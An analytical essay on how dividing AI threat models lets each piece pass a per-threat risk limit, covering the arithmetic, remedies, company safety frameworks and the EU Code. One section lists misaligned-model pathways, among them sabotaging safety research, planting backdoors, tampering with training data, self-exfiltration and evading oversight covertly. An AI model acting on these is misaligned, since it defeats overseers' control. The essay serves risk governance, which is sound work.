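# Splitting AI threat models so that each passes its own risk limit

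## How dividing a risk gets it under a limit

A developer that wants to release an advanced AI system may have to show that the risk is acceptable, commonly by listing the ways the system could cause serious harm, estimating how likely each one is, and comparing each estimate with a limit. A large danger that fails this comparison as a single entry can pass as eight smaller ones, even though neither the system nor the world has changed. Splitting means dividing one risk into several entries that each meet the limit. A developer may do this honestly, to improve the analysis, or to get a risk past the limit.

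### Threats, safety cases and limits

A threat model, or threat for short, is a described route by which an AI system could lead to serious harm. For example, criminals might use the system to find flaws in the control software of a power grid, break in, and cut the supply for weeks. The phrase comes from computer security. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that threats in that field are dangers to a system, whereas people who work on AI risk often mean dangers that the system poses to society. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, prefer the term "risk model" for a map of the pathways from risk factors to harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, use "threat modeling" mainly for cases with an adversary who intends the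 harm. Engineers in older industries use the term "scenario" for one cause that leads to one harmful outcome.

All three works treat risk as a combination of likelihood and severity. If the severity is fixed, for example at "a catastrophe that kills thousands of people," the risk becomes a single probability that an analyst can compare with a limit.

Developers often compare a risk with its limit in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), makers of aircraft, medical devices and defense software have to produce safety cases, which put the burden of proof on the developer to show that the product stays within the regulator's maximum risk. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to AI. The developer argues that the probability of its AI systems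 causing a catastrophe during a stated deployment window is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%.

That threshold applies to catastrophe as a whole. "The system won't cause a catastrophe" is too vague to test, so an early step in the procedure of Clymer and colleagues is to break it into claims about concrete threats, such as the claim that the system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, will not leave the company's server. The developer then argues that each unacceptable outcome is unlikely. Assigning probabilities to the separate claims and combining them into one overall figure is optional, so a developer can reach a verdict on each claim without estimating the total risk.

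A developer or regulator can therefore set two kinds of limit. A per-threat limit is the highest risk it accepts from any single threat, and a total limit is the highest risk it accepts from all threats together. AI developers' published frameworks lean toward per-threat limits, and Ziosi and colleagues report that rules for adding the risks up are often absent or left implicit. Applying a per-threat limit requires deciding what counts as one threat, and researchers have not agreed on how to do so. Koessler and colleagues attach every risk threshold to a "type of risk," meaning a group of scenarios with a similar impact, origin or other characteristic, and they concede that the term has no standard definition.

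### One attack or eight

Suppose a developer estimates a 0.4% chance each year that someone will use its new model to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack on infrastructure. The limit for each threat is 0.1% a year. If the developer treats all such attacks as one threat, the risk is four times the limit, and the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back.

Now suppose the analyst divides the threat by target sector: electricity, water, gas, telecommunications, hospitals, transport, payments and food distribution. She counts each possible attack once, under the first sector it seriously damages, so an attack on the grid that later shuts down hospitals counts only under electricity. If the risk is spread evenly, each of the eight threats carries 0.05%, half the limit, and all eight pass. The chance of a catastrophic attack in at least one sector during the year is still 0.4%.

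Koessler and colleagues discuss the danger that a risk limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and one remedy they propose is for regulators to verify the estimates. Splitting is a different problem, because a regulator who verified the eight sector estimates in this example would find all of them correct. Splitting also differs from omission, because every part of the danger remains on the list, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* warns that a safety case may leave important threats out.

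Risk engineers have known about the effect for some time. IEC 31010, the International Electrotechnical Commission's catalog of risk assessment techniques, lists it among the limitations of the risk matrix, a grid that rates each risk by its consequence and likelihood. A more detailed analysis records more scenarios, each with a lower likelihood, and the standard advises analysts to define how they group scenarios before they start ranking them (IEC, 2019). It also warns that the priority of an entry in a risk register, an organization's running list of its risks, depends on how finely the analyst has divided the issue. This can happen without bad faith, since two careful teams could describe the same plant at different levels of detail and reach different verdicts.

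### A fixed limit puts no bound on the total

The infrastructure example is one case of a general result. Call the risk p and the fixed per-threat limit t. An analyst who cuts p into k equal pieces that do not overlap gets pieces of size p/k. Each piece passes if

p/k ≤ t, which is the same as k ≥ p/t.

The number of pieces needed is therefore p/t, rounded up to a whole number. For the infrastructure threat, 0.4%/0.1% = 4, so four sectors would have been enough. Under the same limit, a 5% risk would need 50 pieces and a 30% risk would need 300.

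If a safety case lists n threats and each meets a risk limit of t, the total risk from those threats is at most n × t. This bounds the total if someone other than the developer has fixed the list. For example, ten threats at no more than 0.1% each come to no more than 1%. But a developer who writes the list also chooses n, and each added threat raises the maximum total by t, so the limit on each threat doesn't by itself limit the total.

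Equal pieces simplify the algebra, but the argument requires only that the largest piece fit within the limit. Suppose electricity carries a risk of 0.15% and the other seven sectors share the remaining 0.25%, about 0.036% each. Electricity exceeds the limit, but the analyst can divide it again into attacks on power stations and attacks on the distribution network. If these carry 0.075% each, all nine entries pass. This method would fail only for a scenario that nobody could divide further, but the analyst can divide any scenario by month, because a yearly risk is the sum of twelve monthly risks.

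Koessler and colleagues argue that, all else equal, the fewer scenarios a limit covers, the stricter it should be, because a narrower category makes up a smaller fraction of the overall risk. They cite American rules for rocket launches, which once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. A single limit of 100 in a million for the three combined later replaced them. This changed little, since the three separate limits added up to 90 in a million. The totals were close because the rules themselves named the three hazards, so an operator could not add a fourth.

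### Why the sum does not move

Splitting a threat does not help it pass a limit on total risk. When threats do not overlap, the probability that at least one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. If the analyst splits the water threat, at 0.05%, into three threats of 0.02%, 0.02% and 0.01%, the three still add 0.05% to the total that the reviewer compares with the limit.

The result rests on two conditions, and real threat lists may violate both. One is that the pieces do not overlap. If two threats can both occur in the same year, plain addition counts the joint case twice. Clymer and colleagues give the general rule for two events:

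P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A given not B)] × [1 − P(B)].

For rare and unrelated events the correction is tiny. If the eight sector threats were independent instead of mutually exclusive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^8, or 0.3993%, against a plain sum of 0.4%. With closely linked events the correction can be large. If all eight sectors ran the same control software and a single flaw would expose them together, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 0.05%, and the sum would overstate it eightfold. A developer could fairly object if a reviewer reached a total by adding such entries. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) addresses part of this difficulty with a template for cases with several thresholds, in which the developer declares in advance the function that will combine them and analyzes how they correlate.

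The other condition is that the pieces cover the whole risk. A coordinated attack might do moderate damage in each of five sectors and be catastrophic only in combination. An analyst who asks only whether an attack on each sector alone could kill thousands will miss that possibility. Her eight figures will then add up to less than 0.4%, although the true risk has not changed. Clymer and colleagues guard against a similar gap in their procedure. After assessing each part of a deployment separately, the developer must look for harms that the parts could cause only by acting together, such as many copies of a model attacking at once to overwhelm the company's controls.

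A developer can get a risk under a per-threat limit by dividing it into alternatives, any of which would be a catastrophe by itself. Dividing an attack into stages does not help, because each stage alone is more probable than the whole attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a capable group attempts an attack with the model in a given year, a 20% chance that an attempt gains access, and a 20% chance that access leads to catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe that year is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.4%. Koessler and colleagues recommend dividing attacks into stages as a protection against motivated estimates. For a biological attack, separate assessors could judge the model's effect on ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, with none of them estimating the final risk.

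### A limit that shrinks as the list grows

An obvious fix is to lower the limit for each threat as the list grows. IEC makes a related point when it says that anyone setting the tolerable likelihood of a single high-consequence risk should consider that several risks can lead to the same consequence. In the simplest version, a regulator sets a total limit T and gives each of n threats an equal share, T/n. If every threat passes, the total risk cannot exceed T, however long the list becomes.

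Splitting still pays under this rule, though the gain is of a different kind. Start with n threats and cut one of them, with risk p, into k equal pieces. The list now has n + k − 1 entries, so the limit falls to T/(n + k − 1), while each piece carries p/k. The pieces pass if

p/k ≤ T/(n + k − 1), which is the same as p ≤ kT/(n + k − 1).

If a total limit of T = 1% is divided equally among five threats, each has a limit of 0.2%, and a threat of 0.6% fails. Splitting that threat into six equal parts makes a list of ten threats, each with a limit of 0.1%. The six parts are 0.1% each, so they all pass. Six is the smallest number that works, because for a threat of size p on a list of n threats, the number of parts k must be at least p(n − 1)/(T − p), which here is 0.6 × 4/0.4 = 6. The infrastructure threat, at 0.4%, would need only three parts on the same list of five.

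The split lowers the limit for each of the other four threats from 0.2% to 0.1%. The divided threat now takes up 60% of the total allowance, instead of an equal share of 20%. If one of the other four stood at 0.15%, it would have passed before the split but would now fail, although nothing about it has changed. Inside a company, the team responsible for that threat would have good reason to complain or to start splitting its own threat.

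If teams can split threats freely, a limit of T/n on each threat amounts to a limit of T on the total, with no separate limit on the size of a single threat. Suppose a list contains the 0.6% threat and four threats of 0.05%, for a total of 0.8%. If analysts split the largest threat into pieces of 0.05%, the list has sixteen entries, each under a limit of 0.0625%. The same method works for any list whose total is no more than T, provided the analysts can split the threats finely enough.

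Civil aviation has used a limit of this form for decades. An appendix to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes its origin. During the certification of Concorde, the British authorities wanted the cumulative probability of all catastrophic failure conditions to be no more than 1 in 10 million per flight hour. Analyzing every hazard to prove that together they met this limit looked onerous and somewhat impractical, so the authorities assumed that an aircraft had no more than one hundred such conditions and gave each an equal share, 1 in a billion per flight hour.

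The hundred failure conditions were an assumption that nobody revised for each aircraft, so in practice 1 in a billion works as a fixed limit for each condition. A design with two hundred catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have double the intended total risk. But the FAA also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and it says it has kept the old values because experience in service shows that the resulting level of safety is acceptable. An AI developer who adopted the number without the design rules and the service record would be adopting the weaker part of the system.

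A total risk budget restrains splitting only if someone fixes the total before dividing it up. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed framework for estimating AI risk continually, instead defines the total as the sum of the maximum risks allowed for datasets, hardware and models. This causes no problem while those three components are settled, but if a developer could add a fourth with its own limit, the same definition would make the total budget larger.

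### Ways to divide a risk

An analyst can cut the infrastructure threat along at least six lines. The table assumes even division, and every row adds up to 0.4%.

| Line of division | The infrastructure threat, divided | Each piece |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | States, criminal groups, extremist movements, lone individuals | 0.1% |
| Target | Eight infrastructure sectors | 0.05% |
| Method | Phishing, unknown software flaws, stolen passwords, tampering with a supplier's software, help from insiders | 0.08% |
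| Time period | Twelve months | 0.033% |
| Model version | Five successive releases, each adding to the risk | 0.08% |
| Severity | Four bands by number of deaths | 0.1% |

There are good reasons for the division in every row. A state intelligence service and a lone teenager differ in skill, money and motive, and a safeguard such as an identity check may stop the teenager but barely slow the intelligence service. Targets differ in their defenses and in which experts understand them. Koessler and colleagues observe that information about different types of risk may sit in different government departments, which makes separate estimates easier for a regulator. Dividing by the domain or manner of attack lets analysts estimate risk numerically where the data are good. It also fits how companies test their models, since a test usually measures one skill, such as finding software flaws, rather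 than the ability to carry out cyberattacks in general.

Estimating a risk often requires several of these details at once. In Ziosi and colleagues' worked example of a cyber risk, moderately resourced groups attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, using AI to harvest email addresses, generate malware and write convincing phishing messages. The example specifies an actor, a target and a method. Without these details, an analyst could hardly say which step the AI makes easier or how much more often the attack would succeed.

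Dividing a risk by time is harder to avoid than dividing it in the other ways, because every probability of this kind needs a period. Koessler and colleagues note that aviation sets its limits per flight hour and nuclear power per reactor-year. Shorter periods are easier to assess, and because AI models and safeguards change within months, a forecast for the next quarter may be more useful than one for the next five years. This also makes it sensible to tie each safety case to a deployment window and require a new assessment to extend it, as Clymer and colleagues do. But if the limit is 0.1% per window regardless of length, a developer can get the infrastructure threat under it by applying for three months at a time. Short periods can also leave out slow threats. A limit that counts only harm within twelve months would not cover a biological weapons project that takes several years.

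A risk can be divided by model version without anyone deciding to divide it. Each new release has new abilities and needs its own tests, and developers may naturally ask how much risk it adds to what is already available. Ziosi and colleagues describe how some developers measure this marginal risk against their own previous model, and warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the baseline shifts with every release and the absolute risk climbs unnoticed. If five releases each added 0.08 percentage points, each would pass a limit of 0.1 percentage points on the increase, but together they would bring the infrastructure threat to 0.4%.

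Severity bands are well justified in principle, since a society should accept a smaller chance of a worse disaster. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for more extreme outcomes, and many regulators already set one limit for the death of an individual and another for accidents that kill groups. But severity bands also turn one danger with a range of possible death tolls into several entries. Where the bands have different limits, a developer can also gain by moving a risk into a more lenient band, which is reclassification rather than splitting.

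Dividing a threat along several lines at once multiplies the number of entries. Four actors, eight sectors and five methods make 160 entries, over which the infrastructure threat averages 0.0025%. A yearly risk of 16% would average exactly 0.1% over the same list, so every entry could pass the limit. A conscientious analyst might well draw up such a list, since each entry would help her decide where to put safeguards. A long list therefore shows that the developer had an opportunity to evade the limit, but it is poor evidence that the developer meant to.

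### Four remedies

One response is to keep judging each scenario alone and accept that the limit does little to constrain their sum. On that view, the eight sector threats rightly pass, provided that whoever set the limit had threats of that size in mind. Another is to cap the total, so that the reviewer considers the 0.4% together with every other threat on the list. Regulators could also fix the unit by rule, for example by requiring a developer to add together all attacks on infrastructure, whatever the sector, before comparing them with 0.1%. The infrastructure threat would then fail however finely the analyst had divided it. The last option is to assess the whole undertaking, meaning the model, its successive versions and everything the developer plans to do with them, however the developer divides it.

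## How AI developers' safety frameworks divide risk

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a document describing the severe risks the company watches for and what it will do when a model becomes capable of causing them. None of the three has set a limit like the 0.1% a year in the infrastructure example. They mostly set limits on what a model can do, and each company decides how to divide up the risks. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code takes a similar approach but gives developers less freedom over the list of risks.

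### Three company frameworks and the EU Code

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, contains four "capability or usage" thresholds. The first covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. The third covers misaligned AI systems (those pursuing goals their developers did not intend) that are in a position to carry out serious sabotage. The fourth covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and has committed to analyzing in it the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards. It has also committed to assessing the overall risk, but has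 set no numerical limit on it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical threshold, for models that could open up new ones. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company said on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building. OpenAI was still applying the thresholds two weeks later, when it designated Astra its first Critical model for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*.

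OpenAI has a second list of risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet California law and the EU Code. This list also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not among OpenAI's three tracked categories. OpenAI (2026) calls the older document "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, relies on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds safeguards. The company sets these levels by identifying foreseeable paths to severe harm and working out the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. In September 2025 the domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; and misalignment.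 The company merged the last two in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis of the update. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "holistic assessments" that include an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable, but it gives no figure for total risk.

The EU Code was published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models. Signatories must always assess four "systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also look for others. For each risk, they write scenarios and define tiers based mainly on the model's capabilities. They then judge whether each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable, using criteria they choose themselves. Because they judge each risk as a whole,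 a signatory gains nothing by writing eight cyberattack scenarios instead of one, provided it considers them together.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the limit applies to | Four capability or usage thresholds | Two capability levels in each of three categories | Capability levels within domains | Each systemic risk, with tiers based mainly on capability |
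| Total | An overall assessment, without a number | No stated total | No stated number | Overall risk must be acceptable by the developer's own criteria |
| Who lists the threats | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | The Code names four; the developer adds others |
| Who may change the list | The board, after consulting an outside trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | Google DeepMind | No single developer for the four; the developer for the rest |
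| Outside review | Mandatory in some cases | Four outside assessors began work in 2026 | Where the company finds it required or appropriate | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; reports go to the EU's AI Office |

The lists of risks differ, so the same danger can have its own entry at one company and be part of a broader one at another, even when nobody is trying to evade anything. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU Code each have a named category that covers an attack on the power grid with an AI model's help. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its closest provision, under automated research, recommends that developers show that no user will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

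### Why the thresholds describe capabilities

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues compared limits on risk with limits on capability. They considered risk limits more principled because such limits apply directly to the harm people want to avoid. Their main objection to risk limits was that nobody could yet estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably enough to base release decisions on the estimates. They therefore recommended that companies set risk limits, use them to work out capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

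The published frameworks contain capability thresholds but not the risk limits that would justify them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found dangerous-capability thresholds in most of the policies it compared for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Readers cannot tell what probability of catastrophe a company had in mind when it set each threshold, so they cannot add up the probabilities across thresholds.

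Developers have a practical reason for this choice. They can test before release whether a model finds software flaws. But the probability of a catastrophe also depends on how many criminal groups will try to use the model against a power company next year and how good the company's defenses will be, and developers can't test either of those.

This advantage has shrunk as models have improved. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, points out that the company's best task-based tests had saturated by August, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to separate them. Anthropic revised the definition of the threshold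 in April and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize."

A capability threshold also differs from a limit on risk, because a developer may still release a model that crosses the threshold if it adds safeguards and argues that they are good enough. OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical, for example, meant that the model needed stronger safeguards. A developer can therefore divide a danger both when it decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and when it argues that the remaining risk is low.

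### Dividing a capability into skills

Dividing an attack into stages can make it much easier for a developer to stay within a limit on capability, but not one on probability. The developer can replace a single threshold for the whole attack with a separate threshold for each skill, and a model may stay below every threshold and still be able to carry out the attack.

Suppose an attack on a power grid takes four steps: finding a flaw, writing a program that exploits it, moving through the network to the control system, and staying hidden long enough to do damage. A developer tests each skill separately and sets the threshold at an 80% success rate. A model that succeeds 70% of the time on each test stays below the threshold on all four. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole attack in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, of its attempts. An attacker who can easily try ten times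 has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

In general, if a model succeeds at each of m steps with probability s, its chance of completing the attack at least once in a attempts is

1 − (1 − s^m)^a.

For any s above zero, this approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. Limiting each skill therefore doesn't limit the chance that the whole attack eventually succeeds, unless something also limits the number of attempts. Real attackers face worse odds than the formula gives, because a model that fails once may fail the same way again, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Skill tests can also overstate the danger, because a model may pass all four but lose track of its plan when it has to combine the skills.

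Developers can also argue that if a model is bad at one necessary step, it cannot carry out the attack, however good it is at the others. This argument is reasonable for a model that acts alone, but weaker for misuse, where a human accomplice or a commercial tool may supply the missing skill. For example, a group that already knows how to hide in a network needs help only with the other three steps.

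Some current thresholds are hard to split in this way because they describe a whole task. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers models that can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and a model now meets it if a well-funded team could use the model for the entire process, from designing the agent to dispersing it. But both companies have to choose tests, and a test of the complete process is expensive and, for biological weapons, dangerous or illegal to run in full. Tests of separate skills will probably remain part of the evidence, so whether a model is judged to meet the threshold depends on how the company combines their results.

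Adding an alternative condition to a threshold can only make it easier to cross, while adding a requirement makes it harder. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is crossed if either models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress has dramatically accelerated for reasons that probably relate to automation. The second condition requires both that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress and that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling.

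### Models, training runs and companies

Developers also have to decide which systems to assess together. Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports covers all of the company's publicly released models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. The company expects to analyze similar models as a group and to justify the grouping. Assessing models together gives it less opportunity to divide a risk among successive releases than writing a separate safety case for each model would.

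Between reports, Anthropic must publish a new analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. Anthropic decides what "significantly" means. Models without a public analysis do not become part of the baseline, so small improvements add up until they are significant. This guards against the "boiling frog" problem that Ziosi and colleagues describe, in which the baseline shifts with every release.

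Two documents from November 2026 show how much the choice of unit can matter. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 10 amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus. In it, the company said it had met its threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this new model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. An analyst assessing models one at a time could have reported that the newest one was below the threshold the day before the company announced crossing it.

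OpenAI has begun to describe other units, namely the training run and the stage of development or release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, it wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. It described full safety cases as a goal it was still working toward. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes OpenAI's safeguards by stage, covering research, internal use and external release in turn. Both divisions are sensible, because a model in a sealed research environment needs different precautions from one with millions of users. But if OpenAI later set a separate risk limit for each run or stage, it would need a way to measure their combined risk.

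Risk is also divided among companies, though nobody planned it. Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment, arguing that the overall risk depends on many developers and that a pause by the careful ones could leave the least careful to set the pace. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Even a strict limit on one company's risk cannot hold down the total if other companies keep adding to it.

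### One threat in eight pathways

The most detailed public example of a developer dividing a threat is the section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could raise the risk of a catastrophe:

- doing poor work on safety research across the board;
- sabotaging particular pieces of safety research;
- hiding backdoors in code for later models to use;
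- tampering with the training data of later models;
- copying itself out of the company's control;
- running unnoticed inside the company's own systems;
- sabotaging research at other AI developers;
- interfering with decisions in major governments.

Anthropic has used pathways since at least its pilot report on Claude Opus 4. In that report, Anthropic (2025) concluded that its evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that would require a model to act reliably and avoid detection over a long period, but less reassurance about harms that could result from a single action. An analyst who had rated misalignment as a single risk could have missed that difference.

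The August analysis also meets one of the conditions for a sound division, because it tries to account for the whole risk. Besides the eight pathways, Anthropic considers harm by unlisted routes and harm from deliberately engineered misalignment, and argues separately that the risk from each is low. It then assesses both the risk from each pathway and the overall risk. The February report similarly followed its eight numbered pathways with a section on "other pathways."

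The last step is difficult because Anthropic states its conclusions mostly in words. According to the commentary on the August report, the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low." Eight ratings of "low" are hard to add up. If the word covered anything up to 1%, eight separate pathways could together carry a risk of nearly 8%, and readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic would still call that low. Anthropic could also have shortened the list by merging the two pathways about safety research and the two about later models. Some entries might then have received a higher rating for the same danger.

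Adding up the risks from the pathways would have its own problems. One misaligned model might try several pathways, so a simple sum would count some catastrophes twice. Several of the eight ratings also assume that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without detection. If that assumption is wrong, those ratings are all wrong together. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes.

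### What researchers have proposed for adding risks up

In the 2024 procedure for safety cases by Clymer and colleagues, a developer first defines the full set of AI systems and the setting in which they will run, and justifies its assumptions about the deployment. It then assesses the subsystems separately, and finally together. A per-threat risk limit requires dividing the threats, but this procedure divides the deployed system, so a developer could follow it faithfully and still choose how finely to describe each route to harm.

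More recent work on quantitative risk modeling would make a numerical total for risk easier to calculate. Touzet and colleagues want analysts to map the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimate the likelihood and severity of each pathway. In one arrangement they consider, developers would keep updating these models and regulators would compare the results with levels of risk that society had decided in advance to tolerate. Developers would then no longer set the tolerance level themselves, but regulators would still have to specify whether it applied to each pathway or to the sum of all pathways.

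Two proposals from 2026 directly address the combined risk. *CENTRY* sets a total budget, and the template in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* requires the developer to fix the rule for combining risks in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient one after seeing the results. The companies' own frameworks often lack such a rule. An overall assessment such as Anthropic's is better than none, but outside readers cannot reproduce it because it may not be based on a calculation.

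### Who writes the list and who checks it

Anthropic's own experts draft each Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose part of the board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

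The drafters can add threats to the four in the policy but cannot drop any of those four, because a change to the policy needs the board's approval. They can divide each threat into as many pathways as they like. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group has the corresponding role. It makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI also requires a tracked category to be measurable, so a danger that nobody knows how to test may stay off the list. Developers can also remove categories. OpenAI moved manipulation out of its framework in 2025, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

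Outside reviewers have had some influence on how companies argue their cases. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, where Anthropic had called the catastrophic risk very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion and found significant problems with the rigor of the analysis. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the process.

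Each of the two reviews covered only one section. Anthropic's policy allows this even when outside review is mandatory, as long as at least one reviewer sees each section. Anthropic has good reason to have biologists review the biology, but a biologist who finds the weapons section sound has not judged whether that risk is acceptable on top of the risk from misalignment. Anthropic says that outside commentary should address the overall level of risk, which a reviewer who has read only one section would struggle to do.

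A review is mandatory only when the trust asks for one, or when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, observes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting. The independent analysis of Google DeepMind's framework similarly finds that the company has limited accountability to outsiders.

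OpenAI has gone further in giving outsiders access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work as embedded assessors of the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. This should produce better evidence on how well the safeguards work, but it would be relevant to the splitting of threat models only if the assessors could also question how OpenAI had defined its risk categories.

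### The evidence on deliberate splitting

No AI developer is publicly known to have divided a threat to get it past a limit. No researcher appears to have named the practice in AI safety cases or studied how often it occurs, although risk engineers in other fields are familiar with the effect.

This is only weak evidence that developers don't split threats to pass their limits. Few detailed risk reports exist, and companies withhold parts of them. Readers see the final list of threats but not the drafts, so they cannot tell whether two entries were once a single entry with a worse rating. Developers also have less reason to split threats while their limits are verbal. A company that wants to call a risk "low" can adjust its judgment without changing the list. The incentive to split would be stronger if a regulator set a numerical limit for each threat and checked the estimates carefully,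 because splitting would then be one of the few remaining ways to pass.

Anthropic made the closest thing to a public split in March 2025, when it separated its thresholds for AI research into two levels, one for models that could fully automate the work of entry-level researchers and one for models that could dramatically accelerate progress. But the company announced the change, published both versions, and gave more detail on the safeguards for each level. A lower threshold can also trigger precautions earlier, which an evasive developer would not want. Anthropic later revised the threshold but still announced in November 2026 that it had met it.

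The rules leave room for developers to split threats so that each passes its own limit, but it is harder to document that any developer has done so. Anthropic requires its analysts to state their criteria for choosing which threats to assess, but it sets no standard for how finely they may divide each one. The EU Code comes closer to setting a standard. It tells signatories to write an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, but lets them decide what is appropriate.

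## The case for judging each scenario on its own

A regulator could let an AI developer divide its threats however it likes and still judge each one alone. Many engineers in the chemical industry work this way, and some have defended the practice against colleagues who prefer to add causes together. Their main tool is layers of protection analysis (LOPA), which estimates how often one cause will lead to one harmful outcome and compares the answer with a limit. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) write in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that analysts have probably carried out several million of these analyses. Bridges and Dowell helped originate the method and were principal authors of its first textbook, published in 2001 by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers.

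### How LOPA works

The analyst starts with a scenario that a team has found while searching the plant for hazards. She estimates the frequency of the initiating event, which is the failure or mistake that sets the accident in motion. She then lists the independent protection layers. These are safeguards that could each stop the accident alone, and that don't fail for the same reason as the initiating event or as one another. Each has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work when the plant needs it. The calculation is a single multiplication:

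frequency of harm = frequency of initiating event × failure probability of safeguard 1 × failure probability of safeguard 2 × …

Suppose the pressure controller on a chemical reactor fails once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An operator who hears the alarm fails to bring the pressure down one time in ten, and the relief valve fails one time in a hundred. The reactor will burst 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the company accepts a frequency of up to 0.001 a year for any one scenario, this one passes easily. Some companies also multiply by factors such as the chance that a leak ignites. Bridges and colleagues would prefer that companies leave these factors out, because analysts often misuse them.

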